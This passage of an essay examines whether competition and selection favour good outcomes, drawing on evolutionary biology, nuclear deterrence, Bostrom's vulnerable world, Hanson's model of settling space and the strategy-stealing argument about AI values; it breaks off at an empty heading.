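All these results keep the payoffs fixed, but animals and people can often change what they stand to gain. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let payoffs evolve along with strategies. In their basic game, helping costs the helper *C* and gives the other player a benefit *B*. In simulated populations of 100 players, they started with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, and cooperation quickly became common. They then allowed mutations that raised or lowered the cost and the benefit together, so that each extra unit of cost went with an extra 1.25 units of benefit. Three points along that line show what follows:

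| Cost of helping | Benefit of being helped | What each gets if both help | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 |

While nearly everyone helps, a player with higher stakes gets more from each meeting, so higher stakes spread. But once stakes have risen, a player who stops helping saves 5 or 9 instead of 1. Stewart and Plotkin proved that as the ratio of benefit to cost falls, fewer cooperative strategies can resist invasion and more uncooperative ones can. Eventually defectors took over. The population's average payoff often fell, even as the payoff available from cooperation rose.

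Each mutation in the sequence benefited the player who had it and made a fully cooperative population richer. But the mutations also changed which strategies could survive, and this change led to the collapse of cooperation. Selection favored each small gain regardless of that effect. This is self-undermining selection, although here the players survive the loss of cooperation.

The collapse depends on how the cost of cooperating changes with the benefit. When mutations raised the benefit but not the cost, cooperation remained stable. When costs rose faster than benefits, selection kept the stakes low, and cooperation became more common but less rewarding. In another version, a player whose partner defected could recover part of the lost benefit. The game then stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, and most players took turns helping. The model therefore describes one plausible way for cooperation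 to fail, but does not predict that it usually will. Stewart and Plotkin suggest that some marine bacteria face the required trade-off when they share the molecules that gather iron.

### Muir's hens

In those games, strategies spread by doing well individually. An animal breeder can instead choose which groups reproduce. Hens that live together may peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen that injures her cage-mates can still lay plenty of eggs. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), William Muir describes a programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorns, a common laying breed. He housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a whole.

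In the second generation, 68% of the selected hens in shared cages died within a year, but by the sixth only 8.8% did. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes the cages as holding nine birds each and reports that unselected hens living alone died at about that lower rate. The same review says Muir was trying to improve the number of eggs as well as survival. The two are partly linked, since hens that die early lay fewer eggs.

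Muir compared hens bred from the best cages with an unselected flock kept in single cages. This shows how far the selected hens had improved, but not what breeding from the best individual hens would have done. Writers often describe the experiment as a comparison of the two breeding methods. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, which uses it to argue that universities should reward research teams, explains that the most productive hens were also the nastiest, so breeding from them can lower total egg production. That explanation is plausible, but Muir's comparison does not test it.

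*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* reports an experiment that compared the two methods in Japanese quail. Researchers bred two lines for weight at six weeks while limiting the birds' access to food. In one line they chose parents only for the genes' effects on the bird that carried them. In the other they also counted the effects on the birds around it. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line was no heavier and its deaths had risen by about 0.32 a hatch. The second had gained about 0.52 grams a hatch, with a margin of error of 0.25. In the first line, worse effects on cage-mates cancelled any gain from genes for faster growth.

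The weight gain is modest given its margin of error, but experiments on other species gave similar results. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* cites experiments in which Michael Wade bred flour beetles for larger or smaller populations, and Charles Goodnight bred thale cress for leaf area. In each case, selecting whole groups produced the intended change, but selecting individuals did not.

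### Splitting selection into two parts

An equation that George Price published in 1970, and soon afterwards extended to groups, shows how a trait can lose inside every group and still become more common overall. If offspring take after their parents exactly and all groups are the same size, it reads

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + average of Cov(*w*, *z*) within groups

Here Δ*z̄* is the change in how common the trait is, and *w̄* is the average number of offspring. Cov is the covariance of two quantities, which is positive when they tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. The first covariance measures whether groups with more of the trait (*Z*) leave more offspring per member (*W*). The second measures whether individuals with the trait (*z*) leave more offspring (*w*) than others in their own group.

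In a hypothetical example with two cages of ten hens, aggressive hens each leave one more chick than their peaceful cage-mates, but every hen does better in a peaceful cage.

| | Peaceful hens | Chicks each | Aggressive hens | Chicks each | Peaceful chicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cage A** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| **Cage B** | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |

The share of peaceful birds falls in both cages, from 80% to 76% in cage A and from 20% to 11% in cage B. But their overall share rises from 50% to about 57% (34 of the 60 chicks), because cage A produced more than twice as many chicks as cage B.

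The equation splits this rise into selection between cages and selection within them. The cages average 4.2 and 1.8 chicks a hen, each 1.2 away from the overall average of 3, and their peaceful shares are each 0.3 away from one half. The covariance between cages is 1.2 × 0.3, or 0.36. Within each cage it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−1), or −0.16. Dividing each covariance by the average of 3 chicks gives a gain of 12 percentage points from selection between cages and a loss of 5.3 from selection within them, for a net rise of 6.7 points.

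If each cage instead holds five peaceful hens and five aggressive ones, then by the same pattern peaceful hens leave 2.5 chicks each and aggressive ones 3.5. The cages no longer differ, so selection can't favor one cage over another, and the peaceful share falls from 50% to about 42% in one generation. The average hen still leaves three chicks, so the fall comes from the change in grouping.

Muir housed sisters together, and because sisters tend to resemble each other, the cages stayed different from one another. He also rejected whole cages, so an aggressive hen could not gain a breeding advantage by harming her cagemates. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which selection between groups is most effective: small groups of close relatives that rarely exchange members and that die out completely when they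 fail. Most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation in the wild, though they still debate the question.

The equation cannot settle that debate, because it only describes what happened. Suppose that long-legged animals always leave more young, whichever herd they live in. Herds with more long-legged animals will then leave more young on average, and the equation will show selection between herds, even though the herd an animal lives in has no effect on how many young the animal leaves. Showing that competition between groups made people kinder therefore requires evidence of how living in a kind group affects its members, as well as figures on which groups grew.

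### Bacteria that cheat

Experiments on bacteria can show what happens when selection within a group goes unopposed, because nobody chooses which groups reproduce. When *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium, runs out of food, many thousands of cells crawl together and build a mound. Some become tough spores that can survive until food returns, and most of the others die. Certain mutant strains make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells.

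In a 2003 study, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer mixed cheating strains with normal bacteria and put them through several rounds of starvation and regrowth. Some cheating strains became common and did little harm to the total population. Others persisted only after the population had crashed. Some died out while the normal bacteria survived, and in some mixtures every cell died.

The mixtures that died out are among the clearest experimental cases of selection undermining itself. A cheat gained an advantage over its neighbours in each round, but by spreading it removed the cells it needed to make spores. In the same experiments, however, populations of the first kind could survive with many cheats, much as the hawks and doves settle at a stable mixture.

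In 2006, Fiegna, Velicer and colleagues described a bacterial population that recovered after a cheat had spread through it and it had crashed. A descendant of the cheat acquired a mutation that let it make spores by itself again, and it could resist the original cheat. Selection repaired the damage it had done in that flask, but only because a few cells survived long enough for the right mutation to appear.

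Strains whose members cooperate well with each other can also do severe harm to other strains. Fiegna and Velicer (2005), in *Exploitative and Hierarchical Antagonism in a Cooperative Bacterium*, collected nine healthy strains of the same species from distant places and starved them together in every pairing. In most pairs, at least one strain strongly harmed the other. In a majority, the harm was mutual and reduced the total number of spores, sometimes to none. Which strain came out ahead depended mainly on how each responded to being mixed, and much less on how well each made spores alone, so knowing the winners would reveal little about which strain formed the best colony on its own.

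*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* (Schuster, Foxall and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show how cheating can drive a whole population extinct even without any misfortune. Food flows into a vessel at a steady rate while liquid flows out, carrying cells with it. The cells must digest the food with an enzyme before they can use it. Cooperators use part of what they take in to make the enzyme, while cheats put all of it into growth. Both live on the same digested food, so cheats always grow faster and the cooperators' share of the population shrinks towards zero. The enzyme then washes away, the food stays undigested, and the cheats wash away too. Without cheats, the cooperators could have survived if they had started with enough cells or enzyme.

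The model assumes a well-stirred vessel, in which cheats get as much of the enzyme's benefit as the cells that made it. If the enzyme stayed close to the cells that made it, cooperators would keep more of its benefit. Dividing the liquid among many vessels would also help them, because vessels without cheats would keep producing cells after the others had failed.

### Evolutionary suicide

Biologists call it "evolutionary suicide" when a population adapts in a way that destroys it, even though each adaptation helps the individuals that have it.

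A small invented model shows how it can happen. Suppose that animals of some species warn one another about predators. Warnings work better when more animals are around to give them, but very large numbers exhaust the food. Let *n* be the population in thousands and *a* the average amount of warning, and suppose that the growth rate per animal is

*a* × *n* − *n*² − 1

If *a* is 2.5, the rate is zero at 2,000 animals and at 500. The population grows between those numbers, so it settles at 2,000. Below 500, the animals are too few to protect each other and the population dies out. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

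Giving a warning also draws the predator's attention. Suppose this cost is too small to alter the totals but large enough to give an animal that warns less a slight advantage over its neighbours. Selection then lowers *a* a little in every generation:

| Average warning (*a*) | Population settles at | Shrinks to nothing below |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2.2 | about 1,560 | about 640 |
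| 2.0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1.9 | nothing | any number |

The population falls by half as *a* drops from 2.5 to 2.0, and the next small drop wipes it out. Just before that point, a thousand animals are alive, and those that warn less are still doing slightly better than the rest.

Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen proved in 2001 that, in a broad class of models, evolutionary suicide requires a sudden drop of this sort. If the population dwindled smoothly towards zero as the trait changed, the last animals would have hardly any neighbours to exploit. A variant could then spread only if it could grow in an almost empty habitat, so selection would reverse the decline before the population died out. A sudden drop prevents this because the animals are still crowded, and still gaining at each other's expense, right up to the collapse.

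Later models show other ways that evolution can drive a species extinct. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals*, animals evolve in how they choose places to live, which usually makes their numbers steadier. But if the species has a strong Allee effect, meaning that it tends to die out once its numbers fall below a threshold, evolution can sometimes widen the swings in its numbers enough to take it below that threshold.

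Neighbouring species can also cause the sudden drop. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator that competes with its own prey for food. As the predator gradually broadens its diet, it reaches a point where a few prey arriving from elsewhere can establish themselves. The prey then multiply, the community changes abruptly, and the predator dies out. Cannibalism among the predators can prevent this, so a trait that seems harmful to the group may save it.

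These models prove that individual advantage can lead to extinction, but they don't show how often it does. Daniel Rankin and Andrés López-Sepulcre reviewed the subject in 2005 and collected possible examples, including the *Myxococcus* experiments. The paper on cannibalism, published years later, still describes the theory as well developed and the empirical work as scarce.

The evidence from nature is mostly indirect. *Approaches to Macroevolution* mentions three traits that selection may favour in individuals but that may make their species more likely to go extinct. Large mammals can often win fights and escape predators, but large species need more food and breed slowly. Self-fertilising plants don't have to wait for pollen, and animals that reproduce without a mate don't have to find one. But the descendants of both may vary less, so there may be less chance that any of them can survive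 a new disease.

A higher risk of extinction over millions of years is much weaker evidence of evolutionary suicide than a flask of dead bacteria. If large mammals die out more often than small ones, the cause may be a change of climate or a new predator, with size only making them easier to kill. To show evolutionary suicide in the wild, a biologist would need to show that the trait spread because it helped individuals, that its spread reduced the population, and that the population would otherwise have survived. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because small populations can vanish before anyone studies them, and fossils rarely show why individuals with one trait left more young than their neighbours.

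## Nuclear weapons: whether technology turns competition against the competitors

For most of history, a war could destroy one state and leave its enemy larger and safer. Some scholars think thousands of years of such wars made societies more peaceful internally and better at cooperating, which would be good evidence for the survival criterion. Nuclear weapons may break that pattern, because a war between two nuclear states could leave no winner.

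### War as selection among states

The historian Ian Morris argued in *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014) that war has made the world safer. He estimated that 10 to 20% of people in Stone Age societies died by violence, compared with 1 to 2% in the twentieth century, including both world wars. In his explanation, a conqueror stops villages from raiding each other because the raids burn crops he could tax, and his richer kingdom can then raise a bigger army than its neighbours. Morris admits that war sometimes had the opposite effect. Mounted raiders from the steppe broke up large empires between about 200 and 1400 CE, and he thinks violence rose again as those empires broke up.

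Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, puts more weight on cooperation. A soldier who runs away is safer than the comrades who stay, but an army of such soldiers loses. As with Muir's hens, a trait that helps the group spreads only if groups differ and the worse groups fail often enough. In 2013 Turchin and three colleagues simulated Africa and Eurasia as a grid of squares about 100 kilometres wide. Farming communities could acquire institutions that held large groups together but were hard to maintain, and conquerors could impose theirs on the people they defeated. In the simulation, war became more intense as cavalry spread from the steppe. The model accounted for about 65% of the variation in where large states appeared between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE.

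That is a good fit for a simple model, but the regions near the steppe also had busy trade routes, and a map of large states cannot show how well those states treated people. Morris's starting figure has weaker support. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson has argued that such estimates rely too heavily on unusually violent burial sites, and a lower figure for the Stone Age would make the decline smaller. Court records provide better evidence for the fall in murder within Western Europe since the Middle Ages.

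Even if Morris and Turchin are right, the people who suffered in these wars rarely shared in the gains. Rome destroyed Carthage in 146 BCE and sold the survivors into slavery. Later generations in Roman Africa may have lived more safely than their ancestors, but the Carthaginians gained nothing from that.

### How competition pushes states into new technology

The political scientist Allan Dafoe similarly argues that a society can ignore a useful weapon or machine only until a rival adopts it. The society must then adopt it too or risk losing its resources to the rival. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology drives history whatever people want, often reply that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe, then head of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that "it's military–economic competition that forces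 us through".

Dafoe's main example is Japan. He says the Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together in the seventeenth century and paid them not to make guns, until Japan lost the skill. This is overstated, because historians have found that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals. But the designs were old, and the guns were no use against the American steamships that Commodore Matthew Perry brought in 1853 to demand trade. Perry promised to come back with more ships. Fifteen years later the regime had fallen, and its successors began learning Western industry. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that Japan could keep to its choice for two centuries because the sea protected it, and that a state on the open steppe would have had far less time.

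One well-chosen case can't establish a general rule, but Milner and Solstad offer broader evidence in *Technological Change and the International System*. They argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. They found that over the past two centuries, countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few states, which is when leaders have more rivals to fear.

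Historians who study how particular machines came about tend to be sceptical, because they find dead ends, inventors with competing visions and decisions that could have gone another way. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can slip into determinism without noticing. Dafoe replies that wars are rare in any one year but common over centuries, so a close study of a few years will miss their effect. He adds that governments often respond to a threat before it arrives, as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of learning from crashes. This is plausible, but, as Dafoe acknowledges, it makes his theory harder to test. A government that builds warships in peacetime may fear invasion, or its leaders may just like warships.

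### When one contest can destroy both sides

Selection removes reckless kings only if their recklessness ruins them but not their neighbours, just as a famine ruins only the societies that stored no grain. Turchin's model depends on many wars ending this way, with winners whose institutions can spread.

By contrast, if the United States and the Soviet Union had used their nuclear arsenals against each other, the more cautious government would have been destroyed along with the reckless one, and there would have been no second trial. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nick Bostrom, 2019) cites figures that put the peak of those arsenals at about 70,000 warheads, in 1986. Competition also destroys all the competitors in the biologists' models of evolutionary suicide, but people, unlike the populations in those models, can see the danger coming.

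Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American writer and speaker on global risks, thinks this will happen to technological societies in general unless they change fundamentally. He says in Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, "Rivalrous (win-lose) games multiplied by exponential technology self terminate." He also believes nobody can stop the technology, and concludes in Civilization Emerging's *How Not to Go Extinct* that "we either figure out anti-rivalry or we go extinct". By anti-rivalry he means arrangements in which nobody can get ahead by harming other people or what they share.

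He explains the reasoning at greater length in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. Lions and gazelles compete, but neither can improve much faster than the other, and the strongest lion is perhaps twice as strong as an ordinary one. Humans improve their tools within a lifetime, while their prey and surroundings change slowly. The gap in power between individuals has also grown, so a president with nuclear weapons can kill vastly more people than a citizen can. When one side invents a better weapon, its rivals copy and improve it, and all sides become more powerful. A national government can stop its citizens from fighting because it has more force than they do, but no authority can force a nuclear state to disarm.

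Rutt, the host, suggested less drastic remedies. For example, countries could tax carbon and put a matching tariff on imports from countries that didn't. Schmachtenberger replied that the countries without a tax would trade with one another and grow faster, until voters in the taxing countries demanded repeal. That could happen, but he also called such reform formally impossible, a claim that would need a proof. A tariff can work without universal support if the countries that levy it buy enough of the world's exports.

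To show that rivalry with advancing technology *must* end in ruin, Schmachtenberger needs all of the following:

- Rivalry continues, and no law or bargain contains it well enough.
- Destructive power keeps growing faster than people's defences against it.
- Rivals use that power, or lose control of it, often enough that disaster eventually becomes certain.
- The disaster leaves nobody able to recover and try again.

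The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which growing power does not establish. Schmachtenberger is right that exponentially growing harm cannot fit in a finite world, but a weapon does no such harm while it stays in its silo. The world's nuclear arsenal grew from a few bombs in 1945 to 70,000 warheads in 1986, and none was used in war after Nagasaki.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing crimes that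 almost everyone abhors, and no institution can reliably solve global problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary widely, so that most pursue ordinary self-interest but a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball:

| Type | What goes wrong | His example |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people who want it can cause it | Atomic bombs that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery |
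| **2a** | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the attacker could expect to survive |
| **2b** | Very many actors gain from acts that each do slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
| **0** | A hidden danger surprises everyone | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Ending rivalry would not remove every danger, because competition drives only Types 2a and 2b. A few people with terrible aims could cause a Type 1 disaster without any rivalry between states, and scientists in a fully cooperative world could cause a Type 0 disaster by mistake.

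The hypothesis also makes a weaker prediction than Schmachtenberger's claim. Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. An event at that threshold would be the worst in recorded history, but most people would survive it, and so might many states. Those states could resume competing. Their governments might be more afraid of war, or they might just be the ones that had the best shelters.

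Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that his hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. Even if it is true, he does not think civilisation is doomed. He considers much stronger policing and global governance as ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Both have dangers, since a government could also use mass surveillance to crush its opponents.

### How risk adds up over time

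If the chance of a final catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over a thousand years it falls to about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. This arithmetic is the basis for the idea that rivals who keep taking small risks must eventually lose.

If the yearly risk changes, and *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on are the risks in successive years, the chance of surviving them all is

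(1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂)(1 − *r*₃)…

As long as no single year brings certain disaster, this stays above zero for ever if the risks add up to a finite total, and falls towards zero if they don't. Three invented cases, each starting at 1%, show the difference:

| Yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 1%** | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| **Each year 0.98 times the last** | 65% | 61% | 61% |
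| **1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4%…** | 95% | 93% | 0 |

In the second case the risks add up to 50 percentage points, so there is some chance of surviving indefinitely. In the third case they add up without limit, so disaster is eventually certain, yet the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87%. A proof that a civilisation must eventually destroy itself may therefore be of very little use for judging its chances over any period that people care about.

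Schmachtenberger could make a stronger argument from cumulative risk than from exponential harm. States may learn to live with one weapon and then face another. Suppose that a dangerous new technology appears every fifty years, and that each carries a 10% chance of catastrophe before people master it. The chance of surviving twenty such technologies, over a thousand years, is about 12%. To do much better, people would need to handle each new technology more safely than the last. He tells Rutt something similar, that preventing one disaster at a time gains little time.

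### Whether the nuclear rivals lowered their own risk

Competition may keep risk high. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) uses game theory to argue that rational developers will be very reckless with a technology that might "blow up" if it also gives them a large advantage over their competitors. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, came close to testing this. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that the calculations had instead left a 1% chance of ignition, which would take ten more years of study to rule out. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Weapons scientists' calculations were also sometimes wrong. In 1954 they expected one hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about 6 million tons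 of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million tons.

Using a bomb is different from developing one, because the other side may be able to retaliate. Suppose that a country loses nothing if there is peace, 100 if it suffers a surprise attack, and only 10 if it attacks first, because its attack destroys nearly all the enemy's weapons. If its leader thinks there is a chance *p* that the enemy will attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so striking first looks better when *p* is above 10%. The enemy's leaders can work this out too, so each side's fear of an attack gives the other more reason to fear one.

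Now suppose both countries hide missiles in submarines. Whoever strikes first will suffer retaliation and lose 100 anyway, so waiting is never worse. Many strategists believe the superpowers reached roughly this position by the mid-1960s. They did so by competing, since each navy wanted its own missiles to survive an attack. Competition can therefore reduce the risk it creates, even between governments that hate each other.

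The superpowers were also fortunate that submarines are hard to find. Bostrom points out that if tracking them had been easy, a first strike might have stayed tempting throughout the Cold War. Other ways of protecting the weapons carried risks. The United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air until 1968, when one carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland.

Deterrence does little to prevent a war that begins by mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have used far more. Some scholars conclude from such incidents that the world avoided nuclear war largely by luck, while others reply that a single officer's report would not have been enough to start one. Both may be partly right, because the system had several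 safeguards but people relied on them more often than they should have.

Deterrence also weakened the kind of selection that Morris and Turchin described. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest often eliminated states before 1945 and hardly ever did afterwards. She attributes much of this decline to a norm against conquest, but nuclear weapons now protect some governments too. North Korea's government has presided over famine and prison camps, and its nuclear weapons make an invasion much less likely. Its survival is evidence that it can deter attack, but not evidence of how well its people live.

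The rivals also restrained themselves by agreement. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their defences against missiles, because a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first. By the mid-2020s the world had about 12,000 warheads, down more than 80% from the peak. No world government imposed these cuts, which counts against Schmachtenberger's suggestion that a problem nobody can solve by force will go unsolved. The cuts reduced the damage that the worst possible war could do, but the remaining arsenals are still large enough to devastate civilisation.

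Many of the agreements have since lapsed. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and a ban on medium-range missiles ended in 2019. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, although by the end of 2025 only North Korea had openly carried one out this century. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and let them inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that month that his country would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so such a promise is much harder to check than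 a treaty with inspections.

China's growing arsenal makes a new bargain harder. If two countries each insist on at least as many warheads as the other, they can agree on any equal number. But suppose three countries each insist on at least as many as the other two combined. The first then needs at least the second's total plus the third's, and the second needs at least the first's plus the third's, which is possible only if the third has none. The same holds for every pair, so all three can be satisfied only if none of them has any warheads. Otherwise, at least one has to accept having fewer than the other two combined.

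The rivals reduced the danger when a crisis had frightened them or relations had improved, and they gave up some of the protections when relations worsened. The record therefore does not show a steady fall in risk like the one in the second row of the table.

### How much eight decades without nuclear war can prove

The absence of nuclear war is some evidence that the rivals were doing something right, but it isn't proof. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, 77 years ago. Suppose someone in 1949 thought the yearly chance of nuclear war was equally likely to be 2% or 0.2%. At 2%, the chance of 77 peaceful years is about 21%, and at 0.2% it is about 86%. By Bayes' rule, this person should now lower the probability of the 2% figure from 50% to about 20%.

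A sceptic may object that if nuclear war killed everyone, nobody would be left to do the calculation, so anyone who looks back will find a history without such a war, however dangerous it was. The philosopher John Leslie answered a similar objection with the story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad and hears every marksman miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. The objection is weaker still for the wars that the superpowers might have fought in the 1950s or 1960s, because those would probably have left many survivors, especially in the southern hemisphere, who would have recorded them.

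The 77 years without nuclear war are therefore evidence against a high annual risk, but they don't rule out a risk that is dangerous over centuries. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been about 1 in 3,300, so the risk was almost certainly lower. At 1% a year the chance would have been about 46%, so the record fits that risk well. Another three centuries at 1% a year would leave only about a 5% chance of avoiding nuclear war.

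## The settlement of space: whether good values can win an open competition

A nuclear war could ruin every competitor at once, partly because they all live on one planet. If people or their machines settled many stars, a single war would be unlikely to reach everyone. Competition could then go on for billions of years, so the kind of winner it favours would matter much more.

### Hanson's race between the stars

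*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlement as a relay. A "seed" lands at an empty star and grows a colony, which launches new seeds towards stars further out. Whoever arrives first keeps the star, because a claim would be hard to enforce against ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies want different things, and each acts as it likes.

Hanson's argument applies whatever the first settlers want. If a colony builds concert halls before launching its seeds, its descendants fall behind. After enough generations, the only lineages left at the frontier are those with the highest average speed, counting the time they spend growing as well as flying.

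Losing seeds on the way limits that speed. Suppose a colony starts with one unit of resources and doubles them every ten years. Launching a seed takes one unit, and one seed in 250 arrives. After a hundred years the colony has 1,024 units, enough for about four seeds to arrive and found colonies. If it had launched twenty years sooner, with 256 units, about one would have arrived. Lineages that leave sooner pull ahead, so at the frontier each colony ends up with one successor on average and loses all its other seeds. A frontier colony will also use almost any amount of resources to make its seeds tougher. If the danger is constant along the route and one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger lets one in a million survive, so the colony gains even if each tougher seed takes up to a million times as many resources.

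Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling but leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The resources left behind would include most starlight and most of the mass of stars, which may take the first wave of settlers too long to exploit. Settlers who live more slowly could use them. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed could cover about half as much space. Hanson noted this possibility but did not model it in detail.

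Carlsmith describes a race to settle space in which all parties burn resources even though all would rather go slower. This could be true of the first settlers, who might gladly agree to divide up the stars. It is not true of later settlers in Hanson's model, because selection changes what settlers want as well as what they do. The later colonists at the frontier care mainly about staying there, so they would see no benefit in agreeing to slow down.

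Selection of this kind needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, while settlers in other models cross very long distances in a few generations. *Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post, reports an argument that one solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If so, the values of whoever launches those probes might matter more than any later selection.

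### Minds without consciousness or leisure

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to minds. He imagined people who exist as software and can buy specialised modules for arithmetic, language or planning. If a module does a job better than a person's own mind, people who buy it will outcompete those who don't. They may keep replacing parts of themselves until the economy consists of highly capable components and nobody in it is conscious.

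In his other scenario, consciousness survives but leisure disappears. Music, jokes and parties may have evolved partly because they let people show off their health and wit. If minds find more efficient ways to prove their quality, those that work all the time may displace those that take time off. Both scenarios assume that the thing lost uses more resources than it brings in. Consciousness might require no extra resources, if any mind that can do the work is bound to have it.

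Bostrom argued that under some conditions only a "singleton" could prevent such an outcome. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, quotes his definition of a singleton as "a single decision-making agency at the highest level." A singleton could tax joyless ways of working or subsidise good lives, so that people who lived well would also do well in competition. In the same way, charging the dye works for its pollution changed which firm survived. But Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Both a worldwide democracy and a worldwide dictatorship would qualify.

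Scott Alexander generalized the problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). When people compete for one thing, some can gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. The others must then follow or drop out, and nobody ends up ahead, as with the elks' antlers. He called such situations multipolar traps and named the force behind them Moloch, after a god in a poem by Allen Ginsberg. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the essay and counts fourteen examples. One is an auction for a dollar in which the two highest bidders both pay their bids. A bidder who has offered 95 cents and been outbid at a dollar loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins, so both may keep bidding far beyond the prize's value.

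*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, argues that Alexander treats people as wholly selfish, and that making them even 5% less selfish would change the result. This is a good point about fisheries and offices, where a few public-spirited people can organise the rest or punish cheats. It applies much less to Hanson's frontier, where the most selfish 1% can leave and never deal with the others again.

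Alexander considered whether a society could isolate itself under an authoritarian government that forbids sacrificing values to compete, but concluded that it would probably lose to foreigners without such limits. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", an entity powerful enough to protect human values everywhere. Huxley had also compared ethics to gardening, but his gardener had to protect only one plot.

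### Losing a race that everyone regrets and losing to a rival who enjoys it

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay does not separate two problems well enough. One is negative-sum competition, such as an arms race between states that would both rather spend the money at home. Both have a reason to seek a bargain, but one they can trust is hard to get. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about this problem because better technology may make promises easier to check and enforce.

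The other problem concerns the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). It holds that agents with good values can copy any competitor's winning strategy, and so have no built-in disadvantage. Someone who wants happy people can fight, trade and gather resources exactly like a paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that wants only to make paperclips. The two need to differ only at the end, when each decides how to use its resources.

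Christiano's argument comes from Jessica Taylor. Suppose an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, there are a hundred equal players. By symmetry, each should expect 1% of the future, so the humans together should expect 99%. The argument assumes that the players compete for a fixed total and that values do not affect how well anyone competes.

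Carlsmith sets aside two more familiar worries. He expects machines to outdo humans at nearly all work eventually, but human values might still direct that work, just as a parent's values direct the guard she hires for her children, even if she is not a good fighter herself. He also supposes that people have learned to make AI systems pursue whatever goals they choose, and argues that good values might still be at a disadvantage because of their content. He thinks this is the clearest way to state what worries many people about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence even if each AI did as its owners wished.

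### The colonist who burns each galaxy for a 1% gain in speed

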